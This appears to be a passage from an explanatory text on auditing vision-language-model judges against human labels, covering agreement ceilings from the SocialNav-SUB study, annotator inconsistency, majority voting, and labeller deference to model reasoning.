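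A vision-language model's labels have to be checked against human labels again, on new behaviour, whenever the agent has changed noticeably. The model can judge early failures well and still do badly on the ones that remain after training. But small audits detect only large declines in agreement. If agreement falls from 90% to 84% between two samples of 200 labels, the 6-point drop is within the margin of error for the difference, which is nearly 7 points. Reading the individual errors may reveal a problem sooner than tracking the percentage, because a new kind of mistake can stand out after four or five examples.

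Human labels also need checking. Li and colleagues had one group of people inspect sampled demonstrations and their scores, and a second group review that work. The reviewers initially disagreed on 11.8% of cases, which they then examined together. A developer who treated one reviewer's opinion as the truth would have counted many of those disagreements as the judge's mistakes.

### When people disagree with each other

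Suppose that on every pair in a test, 80% of people would prefer the first clip and 20% the second. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a judge that copied one of them exactly would agree with the other only 68% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority answer would agree with a random person 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible on these pairs.

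Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of ceiling in *SocialNav-SUB*. They took 60 short scenes of a robot moving through crowds on a university campus and asked at least five people per scene multiple-choice questions about where pedestrians were, how they moved and whether they were responding to the robot. Several VLMs answered the same questions from the same images, and so did a simple program that applied hand-written rules to the pedestrians' positions. The table shows the percentage of each set of answers that matched a person's answer.

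| Source of the answers | All questions | Positions | Movement | Social behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 74 | 71 | 73 | 76 |
| One person | 60 | 56 | 59 | 62 |
| Hand-written rules | 64 | 57 | 62 | 71 |
| o4-mini, the best VLM overall | 62 | 54 | 59 | 66 |

A model that always gave people's most common answer would score 74%, the highest score possible. The VLM o4-mini scored 62%, matching people slightly more often than they matched each other. Current VLMs may well do better. But Munje and colleagues also found cases, especially in dense crowds, where the VLMs failed on questions that people answered almost unanimously. An average close to the human one can hide these errors, which are more worrying than disagreements over scenes that also divide people.

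People can disagree because they were careless or because they want different things. Repeating some questions without saying so helps to distinguish these causes. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, each participant judged 20 scenes twice without being told which were repeats. A participant who contradicts their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict other people's is probably just inconsistent, while one who repeats their own answers but differs from others has a preference of their own.

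Majority voting works well against careless labeling, but when people's preferences really differ, it always favors the larger group. If 60% of passengers like a gentle ride and 40% a brisk one, majority labels will train a car for the 60%, and so will labels from a VLM that reproduces the majority perfectly. Such a car needs either separate rewards for the two groups or a setting that passengers can change.

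### Where people are the weaker judges

*SocialNav-SUB* also gives a reason to doubt human labels. One person's answers matched other people's less often than the answers of o4-mini or a simple rule-based program did. The participants came from an online recruitment service, and some may have rushed, but a developer would probably hire people the same way to label thousands of clips. Replacing a VLM with one hurried labeller per pair could therefore make the labels worse, and hiring five people per pair would cost five times as much as hiring one.

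People also share some of the weaknesses of VLMs. In one case, human labellers thought a robot had grasped an object when its hand was only in front of it. On a long desktop run, a tired labeller can easily miss one wrong click in the middle, while a program that checks every screenshot against every requirement is not affected by fatigue. Expert tasks are even harder to judge, because someone who doesn't understand a spreadsheet formula can see that the agent entered one but can't tell whether it is correct.

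Help from a model may sometimes improve human labels. Contractors changed about a sixth of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, but they may have done so because it showed them real mistakes or because they simply deferred to it. Researchers could test for deference by planting a false claim in some of the explanations and seeing whether labellers change correct verdicts to wrong ones. Labellers who check the evidence should reject the claim.

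Help that doesn't suggest an answer is less risky. In *SocialNav-SUB*, tracking software numbered each pedestrian and drew their positions on an overhead map for both people and VLMs. When Munje and colleagues removed the map, GPT-4o's agreement with people on questions about movement fell from 51% to 44%, while Gemini 2.0's didn't change. The map might help people less than it helped GPT-4o, since they can usually follow movement in a video without one. For a long computer task, the equivalent would be a list of the screenshots relevant to each requirement, with the person deciding whether the requirement was met.

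Developers can train agents on labels that people made with a judge's help, but they shouldn't use those labels to audit the judge, because a labeller who has read its reasoning may repeat its mistakes.
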